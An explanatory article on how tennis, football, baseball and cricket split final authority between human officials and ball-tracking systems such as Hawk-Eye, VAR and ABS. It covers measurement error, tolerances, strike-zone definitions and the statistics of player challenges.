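# How Sports Divide Final Authority Between Machines and Human Officials

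## Who can have the last word on a call?

Officials in professional sport rule on many small events in a match, such as whether a ball landed inside a line, whether a tackle broke the rules, or whether a runner reached a base in time. For most of sporting history, officials made these calls by eye, and the calls stood. Since the 2000s, ball-tracking systems such as Hawk-Eye, which use cameras and software to reconstruct the path of a ball, have made it possible to judge some of these events more accurately than a person on the field can. Tennis, football (soccer), baseball and cricket have all adopted such technology, but some competitions use its output as advice to a referee, while others treat it as the ruling.

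### One pitch in Miami

Baseball is a clear example, and only a few of its rules are needed to follow it. A pitcher throws the ball past home plate, and a batter standing beside the plate tries to hit it. If the batter doesn't swing, the home plate umpire, who crouches behind the catcher, calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it missed. The strike zone is an imaginary box above the plate, from about the batter's knees to a little above the belt. A swing and a miss is also a strike. The batter is out after three strikes and walks to first base after four balls. The running tally, called the count, lists balls first. At 3–2, a "full count", any pitch the batter lets go ends the turn with either a walk or an out. In each inning, a team bats until three of its players are out, and a game normally has nine innings.

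On March 15, 2026, the United States led the Dominican Republic 2–1 in the ninth inning of a World Baseball Classic semifinal. The Dominicans had a runner on third base, two outs, and Geraldo Perdomo at bat with a full count. According to AP (2026), Mason Miller's pitch appeared to drop just under the zone and Perdomo stepped away thinking he had walked, but umpire Cory Blaser called strike three, ending the game. Major League Baseball's pitch tracking showed a ball, according to World Baseball Network's *2026 World Baseball Classic* (2026), but the tournament gave the Dominicans no way to use that data to challenge the call.

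Ten days later the major-league season opened with a new challenge system for this kind of call. Under it, if the Dominicans had had a challenge left, Perdomo could have tapped his helmet and a machine would have decided the call in about fifteen seconds. A reversal would only have kept the game alive, because the Dominicans would still have been a run behind with two out. In South Korea's top league, software would have called the pitch and Blaser would have repeated the call he heard in an earpiece. Under a procedure like football's, a colleague at a video screen might have advised Blaser that he had made a clear mistake, and Blaser would then have decided whether to change his call.

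Final authority is the power to give the ruling that stands, whoever or whatever made the first call. Blaser had that power that night. Contestability is whether an affected player or team can have a ruling reviewed and changed in time to matter, which Perdomo could not.

Whether Blaser was wrong depends somewhat on which strike zone is used. The American manager, Mark DeRosa, told reporters the next day that he thought the ball had crossed some part of the three-dimensional zone that human umpires apply, whereas the automated zone is a flat shape at the middle of the plate. Newsday (2026) reported both this remark and his view that the Dominicans had reason to be upset.

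### Tennis and football in brief

In tennis, players hit a ball over a net until one of them fails to return it into the court. A ball that touches a line is in. The server has two attempts to land the ball in the box diagonally opposite, and loses the point by missing both. Points make up games, games make up sets, and sets make up the match. A set usually goes to the first player to win six games with a lead of two, or to the winner of a tie-break. A chair umpire runs the match from a high seat by the net. If a tournament uses line umpires, they call the individual lines. The referee is a tournament official who is mostly off court.

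A football team scores when the whole ball crosses the goal line between the posts. One referee runs with play, and two assistants watch from the sides. If a defender commits a serious enough foul inside the penalty area, the marked box in front of the goal, the other team gets a penalty kick, a close shot defended only by the goalkeeper. A yellow card is a caution, and a player who receives a second yellow or a straight red is sent off. Roughly, an attacker is in an offside position when nearer the opponents' goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent at the moment a team-mate plays the ball. This is an offence only if the attacker then becomes involved in play. Goals are few, so a single penalty or offside decision can easily settle a match.

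### Fact and judgement

Whether a ball touched a line is a question of fact, and better cameras make it easier to answer. Deciding whether a tackle was careless requires judgement against a standard of conduct, so two experienced referees can agree about every movement in a replay and still disagree about the foul.

The *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* from IFAB, football's lawmaking body, separates factual decisions from subjective ones. The place of an offence, the position of a player and whether the ball went out are factual, and the referee can usually rule on them from what the video official reports. The intensity of a challenge is subjective, so the referee should review it on the screen. Offside involves both, since a player's position is factual but interference with an opponent is a judgement. The protocol also permits the referee to use the screen for a purely factual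 call if that will help "sell" the decision.

Other sports divide authority differently. ITF's *Rules of Tennis* (2026) separate questions of fact, about what actually happened, from questions of law, about how the rules apply to it. The chair umpire has the final say on fact and the referee on law. A player can therefore call the referee if they think the umpire has wrongly awarded a first serve, but not if they think a ball was good. Baseball's traditional rule, in the 2020 text at Baseball Rules Academy's *8.02 Appeal of Umpire Decisions*, lists strike or ball, fair or foul, and safe or out as matters of "judgment" and makes them final. All three concern where a ball or a runner was, and "judgment" seems to have meant things an umpire has to decide by eye, as opposed to misreadings of the rules, which a manager could appeal.

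A machine can take over a question of that kind only after someone has defined it precisely. Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) points out that before 2026 it was unclear whether the strike zone had two dimensions or three. MLB (2025) settled this by defining the zone as a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide, with its top at 53.5% of the batter's height and its bottom at 27%. Independent testers measure the players' heights.

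Sports don't automatically give a question of fact to the person or machine best able to answer it. Football's Law 5, in The FA's *The Referee* (2026), makes the referee's decisions on "facts connected with play" final, including whether a team has scored. In the *Laws of the Game 2026/27* (2026), IFAB asks everyone to respect those decisions "whether decisions are right or wrong". A sport can therefore make a decision final without being sure it is correct.

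### From the human alone to the machine alone

The possible arrangements run from no machine at all to a machine that makes every call.

When humans make every call, they can still share the authority. In tennis without electronic help, the chair umpire may overrule a line umpire, but only immediately and when sure of a clear mistake, and never because a player protested. On clay courts, the ball leaves a mark that the chair umpire can climb down to inspect. The mark is better evidence than eyesight, but the umpire still has to interpret it, and that interpretation is final.

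In the next arrangement, a machine advises and the human decides. Goal-line technology, which signals to the referee that the ball has crossed the line, formally works this way, since under Law 5 it "assists" a referee whose decision is final. In practice, a referee who ignored the signal would be under heavy pressure to explain why, so the rule probably understates the machine's influence.

In the next arrangement, one person makes the call and another reviews it on video. Football's video assistant referee (VAR) is this second person. The referee must decide first, even on hard calls, as if there were no VAR. The VAR then automatically checks the footage of every possible goal, penalty and red card. If a check suggests a "clear and obvious error" or a serious missed incident, the VAR recommends a review, and the referee chooses whether to hold one and makes the final decision. A call that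 is merely doubtful stands. Although the VAR checks many calls, players have no right to request a review, and the referee cautions any player who keeps miming a television screen.

Another official can also have the final say. In English cricket, under the ECB's *Decision Review System* (2026), an umpire who is unsure whether a batter is run out may ask a third umpire, who watches replays and decides.

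Cricket's player reviews combine machine and human authority. The best-known kind concerns leg before wicket (LBW), where the batter is out if the ball strikes the body and would otherwise have hit the wicket, the three stumps behind. Whether it would have hit is a question of fact, but the body stopped the ball, so the tracking system has to project its path. The batter or the fielding captain has 15 seconds to ask for a review. The third umpire reports the tracking result, and the on-field umpire formally makes the final decision. If the result is marginal, the verdict is "umpire's call" and the original decision stands. Even during a review, the on-field umpire decides whether the batter made a genuine attempt to play the ball, which can affect the outcome.

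In a binding challenge system, a human official makes the first call, but the machine's ruling is final if a player challenges it. Tennis's electronic review rules state that the chair umpire's final decision "will be the outcome of the Electronic Review". A player may make three unsuccessful appeals per set, plus one in a tie-break, and the chair umpire can refuse a late or unreasonable request. Under Major League Baseball's Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS), each team starts with two challenges and keeps those it wins. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge, immediately and without help from the bench. Even after a call is overturned, umpires have discretion over what happens to runners who moved while the challenged pitch was in play, according to ESPN's *MLB unveils ABS challenge system guidelines for 2026 season* (2026).

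In the most automated arrangement, the machine makes every call of a given type. In tennis, electronic line calling (ELC) replaces the line umpires, and a recorded voice announces "out". The Korea Times (2024) reported that in the Korea Baseball Organization (KBO), the system decides balls and strikes and relays them to the home plate umpire's earpiece. The umpire then announces them. Baseball-Reference's *Robot umpire* notes that under full automation a plate umpire still has to rule on checked swings, foul tips and plays at the plate.

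Even when a machine is supposed to have final authority, an official's mistake in announcing its call can stand if teams can't contest it quickly enough. In a KBO game in April 2024, the system called a strike and the umpire announced a ball. The fielding team was following the system on a tablet that lagged by between 20 seconds and a minute, and its pitcher had thrown three more pitches before the manager reached the field to object. *Robot ump, human error and a hot mic* (Bulley, 2024) recounts how the umpires conceded that the pitch had been a strike but let the ball stand, because a challenge had to come before the next pitch. The league then gave every club an earpiece with the umpire's own feed.

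Side by side, the main arrangements look like this:

| Competition | First call | Who can get it re-examined | Whose ruling stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis, line umpires with challenges | Line or chair umpire | The player, until the challenges run out | The machine, if a player challenges |
| Tennis, ELC | The machine | No player challenge to a line call | The machine |
| Football, VAR | The referee | The VAR recommends; only the referee can open a review | The referee |
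| Major League Baseball, from 2026 | Home plate umpire | Batter, pitcher or catcher, until the challenges run out | The machine, if a player challenges |
| Korean baseball | The machine, through the umpire | The team, before the next pitch, if the announcement differs | The machine, if the team objects in time |
| Cricket, LBW review | On-field umpire | Batter or fielding captain | On-field umpire, guided by the tracking result unless it is marginal |

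### Error rate and overturn rate

Arguments about officiating often cite two percentages that are easy to confuse. The error rate is the share of all calls that are wrong by the chosen benchmark. The overturn rate is the share of challenged calls that a review reverses.

In a hypothetical game, an umpire calls 160 pitches and gets 8 of them wrong, an error rate of 5%. Players challenge 4 calls and win 2, an overturn rate of 50%. Treating the overturn rate as the umpire's error rate would overstate it by a factor of ten, because the overturn rate leaves out the 156 calls that nobody challenged. Of those, 150 were right, and the 6 that were wrong still stand.

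Now take a much worse umpire, who gets 24 of the 160 wrong, or 15%. If players again challenge 4 calls and win 2, the overturn rate is again 50%. (They would probably win more than that, with so many bad calls to choose from, but nothing in the arithmetic guarantees it.)

The real figures from baseball's 2025 spring trial resemble the first umpire's. Over 288 games, MLB counted 4.1 challenges per game, of which 52.2% succeeded. But players challenged only 2.6% of called pitches, so about 1.4% of all called pitches were overturned. The error rate, measured against the automated zone, was at least that high, because it also includes mistakes that nobody challenged. Challenge data alone cannot be used to count those.

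An overturn rate also depends on who challenges and when. In those games, catchers won 56% of their challenges and pitchers only 41%. Players challenged 1.9% of calls on the first pitch to a batter and won 57% of those challenges. On a full count, they challenged 6.9% and won 44%, most likely because they take more risks when more is at stake.

The error rate has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the benchmark. Umpire Scorecards used to penalise umpires only for near-certain mistakes, because nobody could state exactly where the zone ended. For 2026 it adopted the ABS zone and dropped that allowance. It estimated that, even if umpires called every pitch exactly as before, dropping the allowance would add 1.5 wrong calls per hundred and the new zone would add about 0.5 more.

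## How accurate are the machines, and who decides what counts as correct?

Whether a machine is more accurate than an official depends on how well the machine measures where the ball went and on the benchmark it measures against, which someone in the sport has to choose.

### From camera images to a line call

Hawk-Eye is the best-known tracking system in tennis, and baseball's ABS uses it too. Hawk-Eye's *Electronic Line Calling Technology* (2016) describes a system with up to ten cameras around a court. Ingenia's *Wimbledon's technology is on point* (2025) reports that by 2025 Wimbledon was using about 12 cameras, which took 340 frames a second.

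Before play, technicians calibrate the cameras by working out exactly where each one is, which way it points and where the court lines fall in its picture. Wind, one of the conditions Hawk-Eye tests for, can shake a camera and upset the calibration.

During a rally, the software looks for the ball in each image and marks its centre. A single camera can only give a direction, because the ball could be anywhere along a straight line from the lens. A second camera in a different place gives another line, and the ball is where the two lines meet. The software repeats this process, called triangulation, for every frame and fits a smooth path through the resulting positions.

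The software calculates where the ball landed from its path, because the cameras may not catch the instant when the ball first touches the ground. When cameras record 340 frames a second, a ball travelling at 150 miles per hour moves about 20 centimetres between frames.

The ball also touches an area of the court rather than a single point. The ITF's *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026), the rules under which tennis approves these systems, explains that a ball flattens when it hits the ground, and more so the faster it comes down. Two balls on almost the same path can therefore differ in whether they touch a line. Most balls also slide or roll before they leave the surface, and how far depends on speed, spin, angle and the type of court. The software has to estimate the whole contact area and check whether any of it overlaps the line's stored position. In live use at the top level, the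 "out" call should come about 0.15 seconds after the bounce. The LTA, the British governing body, says the tracking is the same whether players have to request a review or the machine calls every ball.

Ball marks on the court can also mislead, though players often trust them more than the animation. The ITF notes that a bouncing ball can disturb grains of clay it never touched, which makes the mark larger than the contact area. On a hard court the mark can be too small, because the ball may not press hard enough to leave one until some time after it lands.

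*You cannot be serious!* (2008), a critique of Hawk-Eye by the Cardiff University sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, describes a disputed call on a hard court in Dubai in 2007. Hawk-Eye showed that a shot by Mikhail Youzhny had touched the line, but Rafael Nadal could see a mark outside it. The chair umpire and even Youzhny thought the ball was out, but Hawk-Eye's ruling stood. The players and umpire may well have been right, but the mark would have looked the same if the ball had touched the line and begun to leave a mark only after sliding past it.

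The machine's call can prevail even on clay, where players are used to relying on ball marks. Tennis Now reports that Hailey Baptiste asked an umpire which to follow if the mark showed a ball out but the machine called it in, and that the umpire told her to go with the machine.

### How large the errors are

Hawk-Eye has given several figures for its average error in tennis. Its website gave 3.6 mm when Collins and Evans wrote, and its 2016 brochure gives 2.6 mm, based on 2006 ITF tests that compared the system with a high-speed camera. The Mary Sue's *Hawk-Eye, The Line-Calling Sports Camera, Might Not Be As Accurate* quotes an article in The Conversation saying that the company claimed to have improved from 3.6 mm to 2.2 mm. It is hard to judge a particular close call from an average error without also knowing how widely the errors spread around it, and Collins and Evans could not find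 that information.

Under tennis's approval rules, a system at the gold level, meant for the biggest tournaments, must make the right call on every test ball that lands within 100 mm of the outside edge of the line. A wrong call doesn't count as a failure if the ball landed within 5 mm of the edge. The average error on any one line may not exceed 5 mm, and no single error may exceed 10 mm.

An ITF spokesman gave Collins and Evans two examples. If a ball lands 4 mm out and the system measures it as 2 mm in, the call is wrong but acceptable. If the system measures the same ball as 8 mm in, it fails, because the error is 12 mm. The 5 mm and 10 mm limits have not changed since.

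The testers usually fire balls from a cannon three to five metres from the landing spot and use calibrated high-speed video to find the true point of impact to the nearest millimetre. They need at least ten impacts at each of five or more places on the court. In 2008 a full evaluation used 80 to 120 impacts, and about a tenth landed within 5 mm of the line's edge. Collins and Evans worked out that the testers might have seen Hawk-Eye make only 6 to 15 of the hardest calls.

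Later checks, usually on site before a tournament, use a score:

(average error in mm + number of errors above 10 mm + number of wrong calls outside the 5 mm tolerance) ÷ √(number of shots) × 10

A gold-level system passes if it scores below 10 after 30 shots. With an average error of 3.6 mm and no other faults, it would score 6.6. One wrong call outside the tolerance would raise the score to 8.4, and two would raise it to 10.2, so the system would need more shots at a fourth location. Ten shots there without another fault would lower the score to about 8.9, which is a pass. A system can therefore make two errors that would have counted against it in the original approval test and still go into use that week. The shots in these checks normally arrive at 80 to 120 km/h, so the checks don't establish how accurate the system is on the fastest serves. Collins and Evans suspected that errors would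 be largest along the direction of travel of a fast ball.

Their method also gives a rough idea of what an average error of 3.6 mm means for a close call. If the errors at right angles to the line follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), their standard deviation is about 4.5 mm, because the mean absolute error of a normal distribution is about 0.8 of its standard deviation. A ball measured as 2 mm out was really in only if the system placed it at least 2 mm too far out. That is an error of at least 0.44 standard deviations in one direction, which occurs about 33% of the time. For a ball measured as 10 mm out, the error would have to be at least 2.2 standard deviations, which occurs slightly more than 1% of the time.

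| Measured distance out | Chance the ball was in, if the mean error is 3.6 mm | Chance the ball was in, if the mean error is 2.2 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 41% | 36% |
| 2 mm | 33% | 23% |
| 5 mm | 13% | 3.5% |
| 10 mm | 1.3% | About 0.01% |

These numbers depend on three assumptions: the system has no bias inwards or outwards, its errors have the same spread for every kind of shot, and, before the measurement, the ball was equally likely to land anywhere close to the line. The calculation also leaves out what the players and officials saw. If no error ever exceeded 10 mm, as the approval rules require of the test shots, the chance in the bottom row would be zero.

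Baseball's figures suggest that the bell curve may exaggerate the large errors. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Baseball*, a study of how ABS came about, cite league officials as putting the median error at 0.17 inches (4.3 mm), with 99% confidence that an error is within 0.48 inches (12 mm). On a one-dimensional bell curve with that median, the 99% limit would be about 0.65 inches. (The league may instead be describing distance in two dimensions, in which case a bell curve fits its figures fairly well.)

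Most balls in a match land far enough from a line that an error of a few millimetres wouldn't change the call. For those balls, the main risk is that the system fails outright, for example by not tracking the ball at all.

### Offside and the moment of the pass

An offside decision depends on where the players were when a team-mate played the ball, so the system has to identify that moment accurately as well as the players' positions. The Premier League, England's top division, began using semi-automated offside technology in April 2025. According to the Premier League's *Semi-automated offside technology*, up to 30 cameras track the ball and as many as 10,000 points on each player's body surface. The software proposes a "kick-point", the moment the passer played the ball, and draws lines at the relevant parts of the attacker and the second-last defender. Only parts that can legally score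 a goal count. The VAR then checks that the software has chosen the right moment, players and body parts, which is why the system is called "semi-automated".

FIFA, football's world governing body, used a different set-up at the 2026 World Cup. Refereeing World's *Advanced SAOT at World Cup 2026* (2026) reproduces FIFA's description of the system, in which 16 cameras record 29 points on each player, typically 50 times a second, and a sensor in the ball adds data where available. When a player is clearly offside, the system sends an audio signal straight to the officials on the field, who can stop play without waiting for the VAR.

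Timing the pass is a source of error in offside decisions. Several of the Premier League's cameras take 100 frames a second. If the pass happens between two frames and the system uses the nearer one, the timing can be wrong by up to five thousandths of a second. An attacker running at 8 metres per second covers 4 cm in that time, and a defender moving the other way adds to the discrepancy. With the 50-frame broadcast cameras that VARs used before, the attacker's movement alone could account for 8 cm. Software can reduce the error by estimating positions between frames, but a drawn line a few millimetres wide would still overstate the precision of the measurement.

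The Premier League applies a 5 cm tolerance in the attacker's favour when judging offside. Empire of the Kop's *Wirtz was offside but VAR still allowed Fulham goal to stand* (2026) cites the BBC's explanation that the margin covers imperfections in the technology, including doubt about the exact moment of the pass. BBC's *Why VAR offside images are not always what they seem* says that every other competition judges offside to the millimetre. In January 2026, Florian Wirtz's goal for Liverpool against Fulham stood even though he was just offside. Planet Football pointed out that the goal would not have counted in the Champions League.

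A tolerance gives the attacker the benefit of the doubt, but it doesn't get rid of close calls. The system is no better at telling a toe 4.9 cm ahead, which is onside, from one 5.1 cm ahead, which is offside, than it was at telling 1 mm from zero. A player measured as slightly ahead may really have been level, and the Premier League has chosen to let some offside goals stand rather than disallow that player's goal.

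When the league introduced the system, it also said that its offside calls that season had been "adjudged to be 100 per cent correct" and that the new technology would make them faster without changing their accuracy. "Correct" here can only mean correct under the league's own procedure, which includes a tolerance. Some of the same decisions would be mistakes in a competition with no tolerance.

### What the animation leaves out

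Collins and Evans accepted that Hawk-Eye is probably more accurate than a human umpire in most circumstances, but they objected to how broadcasters and tournaments present its results. Every measurement has some error, yet the animation shows the ball and the line with sharp edges, and viewers can easily mistake it for a recording. They wanted the graphics to show the uncertainty, for example as a circle around the ball or a percentage beside the verdict. They also hoped that sports fans, who pick up statistics readily when they care about the result, would learn something about measurement in general.

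Their main example was the 2007 Wimbledon final. An official called a shot by Nadal out, Nadal challenged, and Hawk-Eye showed the ball touching the baseline by 1 mm. Roger Federer, annoyed, asked the umpire to have the system turned off. With a mean error of 3.6 mm and the assumptions above, there was about a 41% chance that the ball was out. The ITF told Collins and Evans that Hawk-Eye could make the wrong call if a ball landed close enough to the edge. According to Hawk-Eye's own analysis, the ball was likely 1 mm in, but this could not be proved conclusively.

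Hawk-Eye also replied, more convincingly, that people predictably misjudge such shots. A fast ball can touch the back of the line, skid, and rise from the court well beyond it, so it looks out to everyone watching, even on a television replay. Collins and Evans agreed that this might explain the disagreement, but argued that if so, the technology had changed the game slightly, because umpires had always called those balls out.

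Collins and Evans themselves discuss a more radical answer, which is to make the machine's output the definition of "in". Cricket does something similar with the bails, two small pieces of wood that rest on top of the stumps. If the ball brushes the stumps and no bail falls, the batter is not out, and nobody complains that the bails were inaccurate. Players could come to see a 1 mm call as bad luck too. This would settle arguments, but only if everyone knows that the call is a convention, and an animation that looks like a photograph encourages people to believe it shows exactly where the ball landed.

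Error bars also pose a practical difficulty, because an umpire who learns that a ball was 59% likely to be in still has to award the point to someone. Giving it to the player with the better odds produces the same ruling as before, though the loser would know how close the call was. For the uncertainty to affect the result, a sport needs a further rule, such as the Premier League's tolerance or cricket's "umpire's call", which leaves marginal decisions with the human. Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate* lists a 2012 paper in which Collins and Evans argued that cricket uses Hawk-Eye well and tennis uses it badly.

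Tennis's approach is still defensible. If the errors are small and don't favour either player, a call within a couple of millimetres is a bit like a weighted coin toss, and players might reasonably prefer that to a human call with larger errors. This argument supports the ruling but doesn't answer the objection to the picture.

Sports bodies still make the kind of claim that worried Collins and Evans. FIFA says its offside animation "perfectly details the position of the players' limbs", but in its account of how it tests offside lines, it acknowledges a known degree of error, which depends partly on which pixel someone selects. The Premier League, by contrast, allows for error but doesn't show the allowance clearly. The BBC noted that a Leeds player's toe appeared to be within the offside line before a goal that rightly stood. The 5 cm margin is effectively the width of the green line, but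 few viewers know that.

Interviews by Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that such graphics affect what people believe. When a player challenges a pitch, the stadium shows an animation of about ten seconds that ends with a close-up of the ball at the edge of the zone. One fan put the system's accuracy at 99%, and another called its margin of error "very slim". Both cited the animation as their reason, since the league had published no official performance figures. The researchers interviewed only eleven fans, recruited through their own social network, so the interviews show that the effect occurs but give little indication of how common it is.

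### Choosing a strike zone

A tennis player who doubts a call can look at the line, but baseball's strike zone is invisible and changes with the batter.

The rulebook strike zone is a solid shape that stands on the whole of home plate. Its top is halfway between the batter's shoulders and the top of the uniform trousers, and its bottom is just below the kneecap, both measured when the batter is in a stance ready to swing. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball passes through any part of it. The ABS zone is flat, and its top and bottom depend only on the batter's height, which is measured without cleats, according to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*. The bottom is at 27% of the batter's height and the top is at 53.5%, so the zone for a six-foot batter is between 19.4 and 38.5 inches above the ground, however low the batter crouches.

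In practice, umpires called a third zone, which differed from both. ESPN had added another in 2001, when it began drawing a strike zone on its broadcasts. By the time MLB began testing ABS in 2019, many fans had spent years judging umpires against a flat on-screen box that didn't match the rulebook either.

Wang and colleagues studied how MLB defined the strike zone through interviews with seven league executives, documents and visits to games. They did not formally interview players or umpires, so the reasons they report are mostly the league's own. MLB changed nearly every dimension of the zone at least once. The width went from 17 inches to 19 and back. The top went from 56% of the batter's height in 2021 to 51% in 2022, then to a point based on the batter's stance in 2023, and to 53.5% of height in 2024.

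The league stopped basing the strike zone on the batter's stance for technical reasons. In the 2023 version, the bottom of the zone was the bend of the batter's back knee, and the top was eight inches above the midpoint of the hips. But the tracking system had no measurement point between the hip joint and the shoulder, and the league doubted that the data was reliable. A batter's standing height is much easier to measure and doesn't change from pitch to pitch.

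MLB chose the percentages partly to make games more entertaining. It wanted more balls put in play, which meant fewer strikeouts and fewer walks. When it shrank the zone, strikeouts fell, but walks rose and offset the drop. The final setting is slightly smaller than the zone umpires were calling, and in testing it reduced strikeouts a little.

MLB's automated strike zone is flat because of curveballs. A curveball drops steeply as it reaches the batter, so it can clip the front of the rulebook's three-dimensional zone and be well below it a few inches later. At a downward angle of 10 degrees, it falls about an inch and a half between the front of the plate and the middle. Such a pitch is a strike under the rulebook, but umpires usually called it a ball. When the 2019 system applied the three-dimensional zone, players complained especially about these calls. MLB switched to a flat zone and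 asked umpires which pitches they would never call strikes. One executive recalled umpires warning that if they called such a pitch a strike, "the dugouts are going to go crazy". The league moved the flat zone from the front of the plate to the middle, where fewer of these curveballs hit it.

This is close to what Collins and Evans had recommended in 2008. They thought sports should adjust decision aids to make the same systematic errors as human judges, so that the game changes as little as possible, and use the machine to remove the random errors. MLB did this for curveballs, which meant giving up a literal reading of its own rule. It was less conservative about the height of the strike zone because it also wanted to change how often batters struck out.

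These choices matter far more than the tracking error. For a six-foot batter, moving the top of the zone from 51% to 56% of height raises it by 3.6 inches, about twenty times the median error that league officials reported. Better cameras can't determine whether a pitch between those two heights should be a strike.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people should treat the technology as the rule itself, not as an approximation of the written rule, and judge it by how players and fans experience it. Their argument is persuasive as an account of where the zone came from, because no earlier fact made 53.5% the right number. It goes too far if it means the machine can't be wrong. MLB has published the zone's dimensions, so if the cameras misplace a pitch by half an inch and turn a ball into a strike, the ruling is a mistake by the league's own definition, even though it stands.

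## Why did tennis move from player challenges to fully automatic line calls?

Everyone can see the lines on a tennis court, so tennis didn't have to define its boundary as baseball did. The argument was over who should judge where the ball landed, and it took about fifty years for machines to be given that job almost everywhere.

### From pressure sensors to Hawk-Eye

In May 1974, Geoffrey Grant and Robert Nicks tested an electronic line judge at the men's World Championship Tennis finals in Dallas. They laid thin pressure sensors under a carpet court, and a computer distinguished the ball from players' feet by its shorter contact with the sensors. In 1977, Lyle David demonstrated another system in Edinburgh that used wires along the edges of the court and balls that conducted electricity. Neither system became a commercial product.

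Cyclops, a machine that detected long serves, reached Wimbledon in 1980 and the US Open a year later. It sent five or six infrared beams across the court, 10 mm above the ground, on either side of the service line, which marks the back of the service box. A serve that broke the beam on the in side switched off the others, and a serve that broke a beam on the far side set off a beep. A line umpire had to activate the machine before each serve and still called serves that landed far beyond the line. People also made the calls on all other shots and lines.

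Television then gave viewers better evidence than the umpire had. Broadcasters began using Hawk-Eye in 2002, according to Scientific American's *Working Knowledge*. In a 2004 US Open quarter-final against Jennifer Capriati, Serena Williams hit a backhand that landed inside the sideline. The line judge treated it as in, but the chair umpire, Mariana Alves, overruled the line judge and gave Capriati the point. Replays showed that the ball was in and that other calls later in the set had also gone against Williams. Capriati won 2–6, 6–4, 6–4, and the result stood, although tournament officials apologised to Williams and Alves umpired no more matches at that year's event.

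In March 2006 the NASDAQ-100 Open became the first tour event to let players challenge a line call. The US Open followed that summer, and the Australian Open and Wimbledon in 2007.

### How a challenge worked

At first, tournaments could decide how many challenges to allow. Most gave each player two unsuccessful challenges per set, and a few gave three. In April 2008 the governing bodies set a uniform limit of three unsuccessful challenges per set, plus one in a tie-break. Unused challenges did not carry over to the next set.

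The Hawk-Eye animation took 20 to 30 seconds to appear, and in the larger stadiums the players, umpire and crowd watched it together on a big screen. Supporters of the system saw this as extra entertainment.

The machine determined where the ball had landed, but that didn't always decide who won the point. If a player successfully challenged a first-serve ace, the server still had a second serve. If a challenge overturned an "out" call, the chair umpire had to judge whether the opponent, who might have stopped on hearing the call, could have returned the ball. If so, the players replayed the point, and if not, the player who had hit the ball won it.

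### How well players used their challenges

The fullest study of challenges is *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis* (Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues, 2012). It uses umpires' record sheets from 35 men's tournaments between 2006 and 2008, which listed 2,784 singles challenges in 741 matches. Players challenged 2.6% of points, and about 38% of their challenges succeeded.

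That success rate may look poor, but a player doesn't need to be probably right for a challenge to be worthwhile. Suppose the player thinks there is a probability *q* that Hawk-Eye will reverse the call. Let *R* be how much a reversal would raise the player's chance of winning the match, and *K* how much it would hurt to have one challenge fewer. The player should challenge if

*q* × *R* > (1 − *q*) × *K*, which is the same as *q* > *K* ÷ (*R* + *K*).

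If a reversal (*R*) is worth 4 percentage points and a spare challenge (*K*) is worth 1, the player should challenge whenever the chance of success is above 20%. This threshold is lower on important points, where *R* is larger, and late in a set, where *K* is smaller because fewer points remain on which to use the challenge.

Players behaved roughly like this. At 40–0, when one player is a point from winning the game and the other has none, they won 56% of their challenges (though there were only 55 of these), compared with 33% at 40–40. They won 27% in tie-breaks and 39% in ordinary games. Abramitzky and colleagues estimated that players got 97% of the benefit of using their challenges perfectly, and would have done slightly better by challenging more often.

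The psychologist George Mather used similar data to study eyesight in *Perceptual uncertainty and line-call challenges in professional tennis* (2008). He found that both players and line judges could place a bounce with an uncertainty of less than 40 mm, and that the judges were more reliable. Dolgin, in *Game, set, matching umpire calls in tennis*, reports that the data covered 1,473 challenges by 246 players. Of these challenges, 94% were on balls within about four inches of a line, and 40% of all the challenges succeeded.

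In Mather's model, the player and the official each judge where the ball landed with a small error. These errors follow a bell curve. If the two place the ball on different sides of the line, the player challenges. If both had equally good eyesight, each would be right in half of these disagreements. Line judges see the bounce better, so players win fewer than half, even if every challenge is honest. This explains most challenges without assuming gamesmanship or incompetent officials.

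Players still varied widely in how often they challenged calls. One top-ten player made 7 challenges in 15 tournaments and another made 52, according to the University of Sussex's *Science uncovers the ins and outs of tennis line calls* (2008).

### The errors nobody challenged

In the matches Abramitzky and colleagues studied, challenges reversed the call on about one point in a hundred, or 1.4 times per match. The umpires' sheets don't show how many wrong calls went uncorrected.

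Mather's model suggests that players left quite a few wrong calls unchallenged. If a ball lands 20 mm out and the line judge misses it, a player whose error has a standard deviation of 40 mm, the top of Mather's range, will also see it as in about 31% of the time and have no reason to object. A larger allowance of challenges wouldn't catch those errors. Dolgin reports that the model predicted "a few" perceptual mistakes by officials per set. If that means even two, a two-set match would contain four, and players may have corrected fewer than half of them. The Irish Examiner's *You cannot be serious? Line-judges are normally on the ball* reports Mather's estimate that 8% of close calls are wrong in an average match.

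A study by the psychologist David Whitney and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. They watched 4,457 points on television and found 94 that the broadcaster had treated as close by showing a close-up replay. Players had challenged 85 of them. But a challenge is a good reason to show a close-up, so the sample probably missed many close balls that nobody challenged.

Whitney's group also found that officials wrongly called balls "out" more often than "in". They blamed a bias in how people see moving objects and, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Scientific Study Advises Tennis Players to Protest More "Out" Calls*, advised players to concentrate their challenges on "out" calls. Mather found no significant error of this kind. Abramitzky and colleagues found that challenges to "out" calls succeeded more often, but suspected this was simply because a player challenging an "out" call is usually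 far from the bounce and has time to watch it, whereas a player challenging an "in" call is often running for the ball.

### Why tournaments dropped the challenge

RNZ (2025) traces live electronic line calling (ELC) from a 2017 trial at the Next Gen ATP Finals, an event for young players in Milan, to wider adoption during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2020 the US Open wanted fewer people on site, so it removed line judges from every court except its two largest. The Australian Open used ELC for all its matches in 2021, and the US Open made it permanent in 2022. In April 2023 the ATP, which runs the men's tour, announced that all its events would use ELC from 2025. Wimbledon also switched in 2025, and the women's tour has been adding ELC at more events.

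The ATP said the change would make line calls more accurate and consistent across tournaments, courts and surfaces, in qualifying rounds as well as main draws. Both reasons are strong. ELC checks every ball, including those a player misjudges or has no challenges left to contest. Before the change, players on outside courts without cameras could not challenge calls.

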